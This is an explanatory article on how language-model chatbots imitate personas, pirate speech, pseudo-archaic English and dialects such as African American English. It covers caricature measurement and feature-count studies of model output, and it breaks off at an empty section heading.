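# How well chatbots imitate a dialect or a historical voice, and where the imitation breaks down

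## What does it mean for a chatbot to take on a voice?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge collections of text to predict how a text continues. Without other instructions, they write in a polite, explanatory manner, the default assistant voice. Many users ask for a different voice, and a one-line request is enough to make a chatbot answer as a pirate, a Victorian, Socrates or a speaker of a regional dialect. The character or kind of speaker that the request describes is called the persona.

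Victorians left letters, diaries and newspapers, and linguists have recorded and described living dialects in detail, so researchers can compare an imitation with the original. Their findings depend a good deal on which part of the voice they examine.

### How a model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, called the context, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens in the context. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. A two-hundred-word reply takes a few hundred rounds.

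The probabilities depend on the context and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. Predicting this text well takes more than spelling and grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a model needs some representation of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches, and some representation of the people arguing in a forum thread to continue the thread. Pre-training therefore gives the model the means to imitate many different speakers.

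A pre-trained model only continues text. To make it an assistant, developers train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting the weights so that helpful and accurate replies become more probable and harmful or inaccurate ones less so. This is called instruction tuning, and it produces an instruction-tuned model. Marks and colleagues regard the assistant as one of the characters the pre-trained model could already produce, which the later training selects and refines, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If they are right, a user who asks for a pirate is asking the model to switch from one character to another that developers have worked on far less. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a single consistent "voice" as one of the aims of this training, and traces of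 that voice can show through a persona.

### What a persona request changes

Developers usually put a persona in the system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that users seldom see. (OpenAI calls its customers' instructions "developer messages" and reserves "system message" for text it adds itself.) According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, one sentence there is enough to change a model's behaviour and tone. Users can also ask for a persona in their own messages. Some prompts are much more detailed. A template in *Persistent Personas* (2025) tells the model to give answers that reflect the persona's "experiences, beliefs, and vocabulary" and forbids it to reveal that it is an AI.

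A request to take on a voice, however long, doesn't change the model's weights. It becomes part of the context, which every later token depends on. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) writes the distribution of responses y as π_θ(y | x, c), where x is the question, c is the system prompt, and θ is the model's weights. A new persona changes c and leaves θ the same.

A little arithmetic shows how an added sentence can have such a large effect. Kang and colleagues treat a pre-trained model, in the ideal case, as a mixture of speakers. With a sum over possible speakers z, the probability of an utterance u in context c is

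P(u | c) = Σ P(u | c, z) · P(z | c).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two speakers are possible. A modern parent uses the old word "physic" for medicine once in 10,000 chances, and a Victorian shopkeeper uses it once in ten. If the context gives the shopkeeper a probability of 1 percent, "physic" comes up about once in 900 chances. Asking for a Victorian shopkeeper might raise that probability to 90 percent, and the word then comes up about once in eleven. The request changes each speaker's share of the mixture but not how often that speaker uses the word. The formula is an idealisation, and Kang and colleagues argue that it fits instruction-tuned models less well because their training holds one personality steady across contexts.

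Since the model's weights do not change, everything it learned about modern medicine, law and manners is still available while it plays someone who died before any of it existed. The model also has no finished biography of the character to consult. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that has supposedly "thought of" an object has not settled on one, and if the player has it generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well. Similarly, the model makes up a shopkeeper's street, wife and politics as the conversation needs them, guided by the text so far. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to improvised theatre.

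Developers who want more control over a character can also change the model's weights. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems, compares this approach with prompting. Prompting needs no training and works immediately for a new persona, but the material has to fit into the context. Training on a character's books or dialogues can be highly effective, but it requires preparing data and training again for each new persona. The great majority of requested voices come from prompting, which *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) calls the predominant approach.

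### Dialect, register and period style

Linguists call a variety of a language a dialect if it is associated with a group of speakers, and a register if it is associated with a situation, such as a sermon, a chat between friends or a lab report. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad mention dialect groups defined by region, class and ethnicity, among others. Lancaster University's *Language Variation*, a page from a course on style, describes dialect as semi-permanent in a speaker, whereas register can change from one minute to the next with the medium, the subject and the person addressed.

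Biber and Conrad use "style" only for features that reflect the taste of an author or a period rather than a practical function. We need a slightly broader meaning for older texts because the language has changed since they were written. Someone who wrote "thou hast" in 1600, for example, was using a current form rather than a decorative one. Here, "period style" means the wording and grammar typical of texts from a given time.

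Any real speaker has a dialect, a register and a period all at once. A London shopkeeper of 1884 had a London dialect, spoke one way to customers and wrote another way to his wholesaler, and did both in the English of the 1880s. Nearly all the language that survives from the period is writing, so a chatbot asked to talk like a Victorian has to imitate speech that almost nobody wrote down. If it makes the shopkeeper talk like a newspaper editorial, it may get the period right but the register wrong.

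Dialects need one more word of explanation, because many people take them for the standard language with mistakes in it. The "a-" that some Appalachian speakers put before "-ing" words is a good test. PBS's *A-Prefixing*, a quiz taken from an essay by the linguist Walt Wolfram, gives pairs of sentences of which only one can take the prefix:

- "The man went a-sailing" is possible, but "the man likes a-sailing" is not, because there "sailing" serves as a noun.
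- "The woman was a-coming down the stairs" works. "The movie was a-shocking" does not, since "shocking" is an adjective.
- Speakers can make money "a-building houses", but not "by a-building houses", where a preposition comes first.
- One can be "a-following the trail" but not "a-discovering the cave", because the verb has to carry its stress on the first syllable.

Most students who take the quiz pick the right sentences, even when they cannot explain why. A writer who puts "a-" before every "-ing" word will sound Appalachian to an outsider, but someone from the region will hear that it is wrong.

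African American English (AAE), a variety that many African Americans speak, has rules of the same kind. In "he be working", the "be" marks a habit, so the sentence means that he works regularly. Using it to say only that he is working right now breaks AAE's own rules. During a public dispute over the variety's place in the schools of Oakland, California, the *Linguistics Society of America (LSA) Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) described it as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected the label "broken English". Because AAE has rules, a chatbot imitating it can get them wrong, and linguists can count how often it does.

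### The levels of an imitation

Take an invented case. A user asks a chatbot to be a London shopkeeper of 1884. Then, playing a customer, she mentions that her son has had a cough for a week and asks what to do. The reply, also invented, reads:

> Good day to thee, ma'am! 'Tis a sorry tale thou hath brought me. I daresay 'tis but a virus, so antibiotics shall do the lad no good; 'tis best he rest and drink plenty. Pray remember that I am no doctor and that every child is different, so do consult a qualified professional. Shall I list the signs to watch for?

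**Surface markers** are the words, spellings and phrases that listeners easily link with a group or a period. The reply succeeds at this level because a reader with no special knowledge will place "'tis", "thee", "pray" and "I daresay" somewhere in the past.

A chatbot imitating older English makes grammatical mistakes, such as "thou hath". The correct form is "thou hast", because "hath" goes with "he", "she" or "it". A reader who only vaguely remembers old plays won't notice the mistake, but it shows how someone can pick up the vocabulary of an older English without its grammar.

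Correcting the verb would not fix the sentence, because the reply also uses old forms too often and in the wrong contexts. A Londoner of 1884 might well have said "'tis" now and then, but "it's" was the ordinary form, and the reply has "'tis" three times in a few lines. "Thou" survived in prayer, among some Quakers and in some regional dialects, where people used it mostly with intimates. A London tradesman did not say it to a customer he called "ma'am". Such errors are hard to see in a single reply, since each form may be genuine on its own. Researchers find them by counting grammatical features, such as a verb ending or the habitual "be", in many imitations and many authentic texts. They can also use the counts to identify caricature, in which an imitation exaggerates a few recognisable traits and leaves out the rest.

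A voice also depends on **what the speaker knows**. A shopkeeper in 1884 couldn't know about antibiotics, which belong to twentieth-century medicine. "Virus" is a less obvious anachronism. The word was already old by 1884, but it meant a poison or infectious matter in general, and scientists first described the agents we now call viruses in the 1890s. Checking the vocabulary against a dictionary of the time wouldn't catch the modern meaning. The voice can be just as false if the shopkeeper doesn't know ordinary things, such as the price of a bottle of cough mixture or which doctor lets poor families pay late, and a model may have little information about either.

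The last part of a voice is **what the speaker believes and does**. This shopkeeper has goods to sell and a worried mother in front of him, but he does not try to sell her anything. He reminds her that children differ, sends her to "a qualified professional" and offers a list, as a chatbot would. A man in his position might have blamed the damp or the foul air, and would quite likely have offered her a bottled remedy. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey by a different team from *From Persona to Personalization*, holds that role-play is essentially the imitation of behaviour in any situation, and that researchers concentrate on dialogue because it is easiest to collect. It also notes that role-play can conflict with the assistant's purpose. For example, the more a model helps the user, the worse it plays the user's enemy.

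A reply can also fit the period without sounding old-fashioned. Suppose the shopkeeper had answered: "Keep him in out of the damp. I've a bottle here at a shilling that put my sister's boy right in three days." This has hardly an old-fashioned word in it, but the knowledge and conduct fit 1884 far better. People who say a reply "sounds Victorian" are therefore mostly judging its surface markers, which everyone can recognise. Judging the grammar takes a linguist or a native speaker, and judging the knowledge takes someone who has read about the period.

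Not every request for a voice calls for changes at every level, and a model can also go wrong by changing too much. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for a spoken explanation of cloud computing in a Mexican accent. The model should give its usual explanation with a different pronunciation. Comparing cloud computing to a tortilla factory counts as a violation because it adds a stereotype to the content. But the same document treats a request to speak like a "realistic pirate" as permission to swear. Most requests for a voice fall somewhere between asking for an accent, which changes only pronunciation, and asking for a character, which can also change conduct.

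### Who asks for such voices

Entertainment is the most visible use. Chen and colleagues report in *The Oscars of AI Theater* that people ask chatbots to be film stars, game characters or even their own relatives, and platforms such as Character AI have built a business on it. Game developers have long wanted characters that can hold an unscripted conversation, and *Character-LLM* (2023) traces this work back well before language models. A chatbot that answers in character is also useful to novelists and screenwriters drafting dialogue. Surface markers may be enough for a comic pirate, but a historical novelist also needs the grammar and the facts to be right.

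In teaching, the appeal is that pupils can question a historical figure. *From Persona to Personalization* gives the example of Socrates as a personal philosophy tutor, and uses it to separate layers of persona that call for different evidence. As an ancient Greek philosopher, he is a demographic persona, a member of a group, which a model fills in from what Chen and colleagues call "statistical stereotypes". As Socrates, he is a character persona, which readers can check against surviving texts. A model playing the shopkeeper of 1884 or a nameless speaker of a dialect has only the group to draw on. Pupils are also badly placed to notice errors, because they are there to learn what Socrates thought.

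Researchers need the most from a chatbot's imitation. Social scientists already use language models in place of survey respondents and experimental subjects, and engineers use them as simulated customers to test other chatbots, as Kang and colleagues describe. The method is appealing for populations that are expensive to reach, and even more so for the dead, whom nobody can survey. For these uses, the wording of an answer hardly matters if the opinions are wrong. If a simulated shopkeeper of 1884 says "'tis" but holds the opinions of the 2020s, a historian who tabulates his answers will get a false picture of the period.

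## What do the stock voices look like, and where do they come from?

People imitated pirates, Elizabethans and country folk long before chatbots existed, and most of the errors in these stock voices date from those earlier imitations. Language models learn from the imitations, in novels, film scripts and joke websites, as well as from old letters and records of real speech. A model asked to "talk like a pirate" probably draws on the imitations first, since almost everyone who writes "arr, matey" is imitating a pirate.

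### Pirate speech

The standard pirate says "arr", "me hearties" and "shiver me timbers", rolls his r's and uses "be" for "is" and "are". Much of this comes from one actor, Robert Newton, who played the pirate Long John Silver in Disney's 1950 film of Robert Louis Stevenson's *Treasure Island*. Newton came from Dorset, in the West Country of southwest England, and Wakeman, writing for History.com, reports that he exaggerated his own accent for the part. The linguist Molly Babel, whom Wakeman quotes, confirms that West Country speakers stress their r's, use "be" in the same way, and say "arrr" for "yes". Other actors on the set also came from the southwest and joined in, according to Michigan Public (2023). Newton played pirates for much of the 1950s, and other actors and writers copied him.

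Robert Newton popularised "arr" but did not invent it. Slate (2007) first credited him with it, then printed a correction. Lionel Barrymore had used "arrrgh" in a 1934 film, probably that year's *Treasure Island*, and a character in a 1940 novel by Jeffrey Farnol uses it too. The pirate's link with the West Country is older still, because Long John Silver has connections there in Stevenson's book. The University of Southampton's *Talk like a pirate* (2023) traces today's pirate to the adventure stories that Victorian publishers sold to boys.

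Nobody knows exactly how real pirates talked. In National Geographic's *Talk Like a Pirate Day?*, the historian Colin Woodard explains that witnesses wrote down only a few of their phrases. Pirates themselves left almost no writing, except for some educated ones who probably did not talk like the rest of the crew. Most seamen of the time could not write, and crews who had been robbing or smuggling often threw the ship's papers overboard.

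Historians know more about where the crews came from. Woodard lists Scots, Irish, Africans and French, with some Dutchmen, Swedes and Danes, and thinks most of the English pirates came from London. According to Slate's correction, however, southwest England supplied more seamen than anywhere else, so it is unclear how common "arr" was on board. Either way, there was no common pirate accent. The University of Warwick's *Talkin’ Like a Pirate?* says that pirates talked mostly like the people they had grown up with, and that many would not have spoken English at all.

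The stock pirate's vocabulary is more authentic than his accent. According to Monash Lens' *Why would anyone shiver their timbers?*, "timbers" were the ribs of a ship's hull, "timber" was also slang for a wooden leg, and "to shiver" meant to splinter. "Hearty" was a word for a sailor, and "lubber" had meant a clumsy, idle person since the fourteenth century. But the article dates "shiver me timbers" to the late eighteenth century, and the great age of piracy ended in the 1720s. A chatbot that has Blackbeard, who died in 1718, say the phrase is using a real sailors' oath several decades too early.

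### Pseudo-archaic English and Wardour Street

The other famous stock voice is the one with "forsooth", "thee" and "ye olde". Traxel (2012), in *Pseudo-Archaic English*, defines a pseudo-archaism as a form that never existed but looks as if it might have. He finds that people without training in the history of English tend to imagine a single past language, drawn mainly from Shakespeare and the King James Bible of 1611, and use it for every century. Guides for visitors to medieval fairs teach almost the same English as guides for visitors to Renaissance fairs.

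To make English look old, writers add a silent "e" to modern words, as in "fune" for "fun", or put "-eth" on any verb and, as a joke, on other words ("browneth"). The "ye" in "ye olde shoppe" comes from a misreading of "the". Medieval scribes wrote the "th" with a letter called thorn (þ), which gradually came to look very similar to a "y". People who wrote "ye" for the article still said "the", and the y-sound is modern.

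Poets made errors of this kind centuries ago. In the sixteenth century Edmund Spenser put the Middle English prefix "y-" on a borrowed word to make "yglaunst", perhaps deliberately. Thomas Chatterton, who in the eighteenth century passed off his own poems as the work of a fifteenth-century author, used "haveth" with "I".

Victorian critics called this style in historical novels "Wardour-Street English", after a London street full of shops selling antique furniture and imitations of it. Word Histories' *‘Wardour-Street English’* dates the expression to 1867. A dictionary entry, *Wardour street*, quotes the best-known definition, in which Archibald Ballantyne, writing about William Morris's translation of the *Odyssey* in 1888, complained of "a perfectly modern article with a sham appearance of the real antique". World Wide Words mentions "withal", "thereof", "wot", "thither" and "varlet" among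 the typical words listed in H. W. Fowler's 1926 usage guide. The trouble is that the style puts these genuinely old words into modern sentences.

Later writers learned the archaic style from historical novels. Overland's *On archaic language* reports that the archaic vocabulary and syntax of J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* remind the scholar Tim William Machan less of medieval literature than of the Victorian and Edwardian historical novels Tolkien read when he was young. A fantasy author who imitates Tolkien is a step further from medieval writing, and a model trained on writing by that author's fans is further still.

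### The rules of Early Modern English

Most of these writers are aiming at Early Modern English, which people spoke from about 1500 to 1700. Its basic rules take a few minutes to learn. The linguist Colin Gorrie sets out most of them, starting with the pronouns, in *What people get wrong about Elizabethan English*.

| Person | Subject | Object | Possessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, singular | I | me | my |
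| Second, singular | thou | thee | thy |
| Second, plural | ye or you | you | your |

Gorrie suggests choosing between "thou" and "thee" by putting yourself in the sentence. "Thou" goes where "I" would, so "I know John" becomes "thou knowest John", and "thee" goes where "me" would, so "John knows me" becomes "John knows thee". "Ye" was originally the subject form for several people, as it still is in the King James Bible, but by Shakespeare's day "you" had largely replaced "ye" in ordinary use.

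The ending "-est" goes only with "thou", in both the present ("thou knowest") and the past ("thou knewest"). Common verbs have short forms such as "thou hast", "thou dost", "thou art" and "thou shalt". The ending "-eth" goes with "he", "she" or "it", like the modern "-s", so "she knoweth" means "she knows". Elizabethans used both "-eth" and "-s", but "-eth" sounded more formal. It had almost disappeared by 1700, though "doth" and "hath" lasted longer.

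Only one verb in a group takes an ending, so the main verb has none after "shall", "will" or a form of "do". Traxel quotes a fair's guide that recommends "Dost thou knowest the time?", which should be "Dost thou know the time?" or "Knowest thou the time?"

"You" had also become the polite way to address one person, while "thou" expressed closeness or contempt. When Sir Walter Raleigh stood trial for treason in 1603, the Attorney General, Sir Edward Coke, called him a viper and added, "for I thou thee, thou Traitor!" Raleigh kept using "you". A chatbot that calls everybody "thou" to sound courtly therefore risks sounding rude to anyone who knows the period.

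Other differences are harder to notice because the words look ordinary. Polonius asks Hamlet "What do you read, my Lord?" where we would say "What are you reading?" Elizabethans used the "-ing" construction for actions in progress less often than we do. They could ask a question with "do", as Polonius does, or without it, as in "What say you?" Gorrie estimates that a writer who avoids the common mistakes with "thou", the endings, "do" and "-ing" gets 80 percent of the way to a convincing imitation. That figure is a teacher's rule of thumb rather than a measurement. A model that knows the rules could apply all of them.

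### Correcting a chatbot

A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT has been severely downgraded*, contains two answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. GPT-3.5 is very old by the field's standards, but newer models still misplace "thee" and "thou" in Victorian dialogue. The user had written a long prompt in imitation seventeenth-century English and gave a diary of 1696 as the example to follow. Here is the first answer, phrase by phrase.

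| GPT-3.5's words | Comment |
|---|---|
| "Thou hast made thy request known" | Correct. |
| "I shall now speaketh" | Should be "I shall now speak". The ending "-eth" doesn't go with "I", and no verb can take it after "shall". |
| "in the tongue of yore" | Grammatical, but "of yore" means "of long ago". Someone living in 1696 would hardly describe his own language that way. |
| "the rules thou hath set forth" | Should be "thou hast". |
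| "I beseech thee, dear interlocutor, to pose thy query" | "Thee" is the right form for an object. "You" would be the safer choice for a stranger. |
| "in a manner befitting the era of our forebears" | Grammatical, but the speaker is again looking back at what should be his own time. |

GPT-3.5 got "thou hast" right and then wrong in the same sentence, so it could produce the correct form, but not reliably. Its two grammatical errors match ones that Traxel collected from human posters on a web forum years earlier, such as "I loveth" and "thou speaketh". The prompt may have contributed, because it contained "who dost readeth" (which should be "who readeth" or "who doth read"), and models tend to continue the patterns in their context. We also can't tell from one exchange, posted by an annoyed user, how often GPT-3.5 made such mistakes.

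The second answer, from more than a month later, uses "thou" with the correct verb endings throughout the part that the user quotes, as in "Dost thou seek" and "what thou dost desire", but the voice is still a stock one. The user thought this answer was worse. The chatbot opened with "Hark! I hearken", promised to play "ShakespeareBot", and started a ghost story instead of waiting for a question. The user compared the "Hark!" to the "Howdy" of somebody pretending to be a cowboy. Some paragraphs later, the characters "exchanged hushed whispers" in the prose of a modern thriller.

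### Dialect spelling in fiction

The stock version of a regional or social dialect depends heavily on spelling. In *The Pickwick Papers*, Dickens suggests the accent of Sam Weller, a Londoner, by having him say "wery" for "very". That spelling represents a real difference in sound, but "sez" for "says" and "wuz" for "was" represent the way most English speakers pronounce those words anyway. Linguists call this second kind of spelling eye dialect, and its main effect is to make a character look uneducated.

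Many readers would judge "Ah wuz jus' sayin' so" to be stronger dialect than "She be working late on Fridays" (both sentences are invented), although only the second contains dialect grammar. In ordinary spelling, the first is "I was just saying so", which is standard English. The second has no unusual spelling, but it follows the AAE rule for habitual "be".

Fiction also taught readers to associate dialect spelling with certain kinds of people. In many nineteenth-century English novels, the narrator and the hero use standard English, while the speech of servants and labourers is spelled with dropped letters and apostrophes. Speech was already a sign of rank on the stage. Hodson (2016) quotes an 1810 play in which a speaker remarks that people who talk and dress like their servants shouldn't be offended if a stranger can't tell master from man. She reads the line as a sign of anxiety that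 social distinctions were disappearing. In the United States, white authors wrote some of the best-known Black dialect in print. One of them, the Georgia journalist Joel Chandler Harris, heavily respelled the speech of Uncle Remus, an elderly Black storyteller who had once been enslaved.

Language models have learned from dialect speakers' own writing, for example on social media, as well as from novels. It is hard to tell how much each source contributes to a given answer. A model that draws mainly on novels will use plenty of apostrophes, and may also give the speaker the humble job and comic ignorance that novelists gave dialect-speaking characters.

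### How researchers measure caricature

Counting caricatures requires a definition. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as an imitation that is distinguishable from the model's default writing and that exaggerates the traits that set the group apart, at the expense of the subject under discussion. The first condition alone would be unfair, since conservatives and liberals, for example, really do say different things about some topics.

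Their main experiment used GPT-4, then the leading model, and a prompt of the form "A [persona] posted the following comment on [topic] to an online forum". Suppose the persona is a nonbinary person and the topic is health. The procedure then has three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 100 comments by a nonbinary person on health, 100 on health by just "a person", and 100 by a nonbinary person with no topic. The second set provides the default answer. The third contains whatever the model associates with the identity alone.
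2. A program converts each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier trains on 80 percent of the comments from the first two sets and tries to tell the rest apart. If it does no better than chance, the imitation isn't a caricature and the test stops.
3. The researchers find the words that are significantly more common in the third set than in the second, and the other way round. They average the embeddings for each group of words and subtract one average from the other. This gives a line, or axis, running from "health" to "nonbinary person", and they measure where the comments from the first set fall along it.

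The measure in the third step is cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely an embedding points in the direction of the persona. With s for the average similarity of a set of comments, the score is

exaggeration = (s_target − s_default) / (s_identity − s_default).

A score of 0 means the comments resemble an ordinary answer about health, and a score of 1 means they resemble what the model writes about the identity when given no topic. If the similarities were 0.2 for the comments, −0.1 for the ordinary answer and 0.3 for the identity without a topic, the score would be 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75, and the comments would contain little about health.

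Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas on 30 subjects, each in a general and a specific version. The classifier distinguished every persona from the default more often than chance. In a second experiment, which used interview questions on contentious issues, its accuracy was above 95 percent for every persona. The exaggeration scores varied more. In the forum comments, they were highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. In the interviews, an 80-year-old replaced the Black persona in the top five. Scores for men and women were among the lowest. On the topic of computers and electronics, the simulated nonbinary person wrote about identity, while the person with no specified identity wrote about computers.

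General topics also produced more caricature than specific ones, and uncontroversial topics more than controversial ones. Health produced the most, so the researchers tested health topics at five levels of detail and found that caricature declined as the topics became more specific. A likely reason is that "health" gives the model little to write about, so the model relies on the persona instead. A simulated speaker is therefore likely to be more believable when asked about a missed appointment than about health in general.

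The method compares GPT-4 with itself, not with real people, so a low score does not show that an imitation is accurate. Simulated women scored low, yet when GPT-4 was given no topic, it had one of them praise her new vacuum cleaner. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss such stereotypes. The embeddings also mainly reflect what a text is about, so the test would probably miss bad dialect grammar. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the problem is not confined to it. When chatbots generate AAE, they can also give its speakers stereotyped life stories.

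### When the stereotype is what the user wants

A stock pirate would do badly on this test because he would answer a question about mortgages by talking about doubloons. Most people who type "talk like a pirate" want that kind of answer. International Talk Like a Pirate Day, which two friends started on an Oregon racquetball court in 1995, celebrates Newton's pirate and his imitators. Babel told Michigan Public that people enjoy the voice because it is "expressive, engaging, and colorful". A chatbot that answered in the speech of a London sailor of 1715 would be more historically accurate, but it wouldn't give these users the voice they asked for.

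Gorrie similarly defends using Elizabethan English in stories set in the Middle Ages. Real medieval English would be much harder to follow, while "thou" and "hath" suggest the distant past but are easy to read. He still wants writers to get the grammar right, because mistakes spoil the illusion for readers who notice them. Cheng and colleagues also accept that a stereotype can help a character feel authentic.

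Requests for the speech of a real community are different, because dialects such as AAE and West Country English have living speakers who know how they sound and may have heard strangers mock them with the stage version. Newton's pirate voice began as exaggerated West Country English, so a chatbot can easily confuse the two. If a user asks for a Dorset farmer, "be" for "is" may be right in places, but "shiver me timbers" is part of the film pirate's speech.

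Some requests don't make clear whether the user wants a stock voice or a historically accurate one. "Talk like a Victorian" could come from someone writing a pantomime or from a teacher preparing a history lesson. Users can make the request clearer by naming the original they have in mind, such as Newton's Long John Silver or the letters of a London shopkeeper.

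## How accurately do chatbots reproduce living dialects?

Researchers judge a chatbot's dialect mainly by counting its grammatical features or by asking native speakers to rate it.

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, used the counting approach to compare AAE in texts by people and by three models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3 8B (8 billion weights), Google's Gemma 2 27B (27 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. All three were small or inexpensive models even in 2024, so the results show what went wrong then rather than the best a chatbot can do now.

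### Seven features of AAE

Dunlap and McCoy chose seven grammatical features that Standard American English lacks. The examples are theirs.

| Feature | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | "I ain't doing all that" | Replaces "am not", "isn't", "aren't" and "haven't", and in AAE sometimes "didn't" |
| Negative concord | "I don't never have no problems" | Several negative words express one negation |
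| Habitual "be" | "He be doing too much" | Marks something that happens regularly |
| Null copula | "Your mama a weight-lifter" | The speaker leaves out "is" or "are" |
| Perfective "done" | "I done lost my wallet" | Marks an action as completed |
| Multiple modals | "We might can go up there" | Two verbs such as "might" and "can" stand together |
| Double comparative | "I am more happier" | "More" and "-er" mark the same comparison |

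Speakers use these features only under certain conditions, as with "a-" in Appalachian speech. AAE speakers can usually drop "is" or "are" where Standard American English can shorten it, so "she's at home" can become "she at home". They don't drop it in "I know where she is", where Standard American English can't shorten it. They also normally keep the "'m" in "I'm".

Several of the features are common outside AAE. White Southerners also say "might could" and "done lost", and "ain't" is used in informal English almost everywhere. Habitual "be" and the null copula are more distinctive. A text full of "ain't" with hardly any habitual "be" will sound informal or Southern, but not particularly like AAE.

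### How Dunlap and McCoy counted

The speech samples came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, which contains 272 transcribed interviews with AAE speakers born between 1890 and 2005 in eastern and southern cities. The informal writing samples were about 110,000 tweets drawn at random from TwitterAAE, a collection of 1.1 million tweets, mostly from 2013, by people whose vocabulary suggested they used AAE.

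They then had the models write similar texts. For the interviews, they asked the models to play an African American man or woman from a particular city and tell a natural, conversational life story of 4,000 to 5,000 words. For the tweets, they asked for 250 casual tweets in AAE about everyday subjects such as music, sports and friends. Only the tweet prompt names the dialect, so the tweets test whether a model can write AAE on request, while the interviews show how much AAE it gives a Black speaker when the prompt doesn't mention dialect.

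A program analysed the grammar of every sentence and looked for the seven features. For habitual "be", such a program has to accept "he be working" and reject "he will be working". Dunlap and McCoy then worked out how many sentences in 10,000 contained each feature. These are the rates for the tweets:

| Feature | People | Gemma | Llama | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
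| Negative concord | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Habitual "be" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Null copula | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |
| Perfective "done" | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |
| Multiple modals | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Double comparative | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

People used "ain't" in about one sentence in 41, Llama in one in 11, and GPT-4o-mini in one in 86. The pattern reversed for habitual "be", which GPT-4o-mini used twice as often as people did and Llama used only once in about 2,300 sentences, a tenth of the human rate. Increasing or decreasing dialect overall could not correct either model, because each overuses one feature and underuses the other.

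Llama also used perfective "done" almost five times as often as people did. Since "ain't" and "done" are both common in white Southern speech, and in comic versions of it, Llama may have been mixing dialects. Dunlap and McCoy suggest this may be why the models' AAE is inaccurate.

In the interviews, GPT-4o-mini rarely used "ain't". The word appeared in 0.7 of its sentences per 10,000, compared with 85 for people, and negative concord appeared in 23, compared with 515. In the tweets, it could write "ain't" when asked for the dialect by name, so describing a Black speaker was evidently not enough. Gemma and Llama used "ain't" more than people did, at 254 and 159 sentences per 10,000, but used negative concord less than half as often as people. This is strange because many AAE speakers combine the two, as in "I ain't got no money". People also used multiple modals in 26 sentences per 10,000,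 while every model used them in fewer than one.

### Which subjects the features go with

A model could use a dialect feature as many times as people do and still put it in the wrong sentences. Dunlap and McCoy therefore found the ten grammatical subjects that people most often used with each of four features: "ain't", habitual "be", perfective "done" and the null copula. They then looked for the same combinations in the models' writing.

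GPT-4o-mini overused habitual "be" in its tweets overall, but it never used it with "he", "she" or "you", although human tweeters used it with all three. It used it with "I", "we", "they" and "people", and with "people" more than twice as often as the humans did. Of the ten subjects listed for the human tweets, Gemma and Llama used it only with "I". So none of the three models produced a sentence like "she be working", which is close to the standard textbook example.

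GPT-4o-mini misused the null copula in a similar way. Its interviews contained 633 cases per 10,000 sentences, compared with 355 for people. The model never dropped the verb after "he", "she" or "they", but it did so after "it" about three times as often as people did. Linguists have long observed that AAE speakers usually keep at least the "s" of "it's" and "that's", so if the count is right, the model was dropping the verb where speakers are least likely to.

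That count is less certain than the others. The ten most common human subjects for a null copula include "me" and "him", so the program probably also counted phrases like "it made him happy", which have no missing verb. The subjects for perfective "done" in the tweets include "hair" and "work", presumably from sentences such as "I got my hair done". The detectors scored between 96 and 100 percent on a small set of sentences that the researchers had labelled by hand, but high scores are easy to get when a feature is rare. 500 ordinary interview sentences would probably contain only one or two cases of habitual "be", so a program that never reported any would be right more than 99 percent of the time. For the null copula, a program that never reported any would score about 96 percent, the same as the real detector. The figures for "ain't" are the most reliable, because any program can find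 that word.

### Are interviews and tweets fair yardsticks?

People often speak more carefully when a researcher is recording them, so the interviews may contain less AAE than the same speakers use at home. The tweets probably overrepresent AAE, because the compilers chose users by their vocabulary, which favours people who write marked AAE. Some of those users may not be native speakers. The tweets are also more than a decade old, and the interviews mix the speech of people born up to 115 years apart. Even a perfect average would not describe any real person, since some speakers use "ain't" constantly and others hardly ever.

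The two collections also differ from each other. People used "ain't" almost three times as often in the tweets as in the interviews, but negative concord only half as often, so AAE evidently has no single correct rate for either feature.

Still, the largest errors fall well outside the range between the two human figures. Llama used "ain't" 881 times in tweets, compared with human figures of 85 and 242. It used habitual "be" 4 times and GPT-4o-mini used it 88 times, compared with human figures of 30 and 44. Dunlap and McCoy also drew ten random samples of 2,000 sentences from the interviews and found similar rates of the common features in each. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, although it can't show that the speakers are typical.

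Counting by sentence is also a problem because sentences differ in length. In the tweets, sentences averaged 35 characters for people, 26 for Gemma and 42 for Llama, going by the totals in the paper. Per 100,000 characters, people used "ain't" about 70 times, Gemma 79, Llama 209 and GPT-4o-mini 33. For habitual "be", the figures in the same order are 13, 14, 1 and 25. Gemma's small shortfall on these two features disappears, so it came from short sentences. The errors of Llama and GPT-4o-mini remain about as large.

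### The life stories

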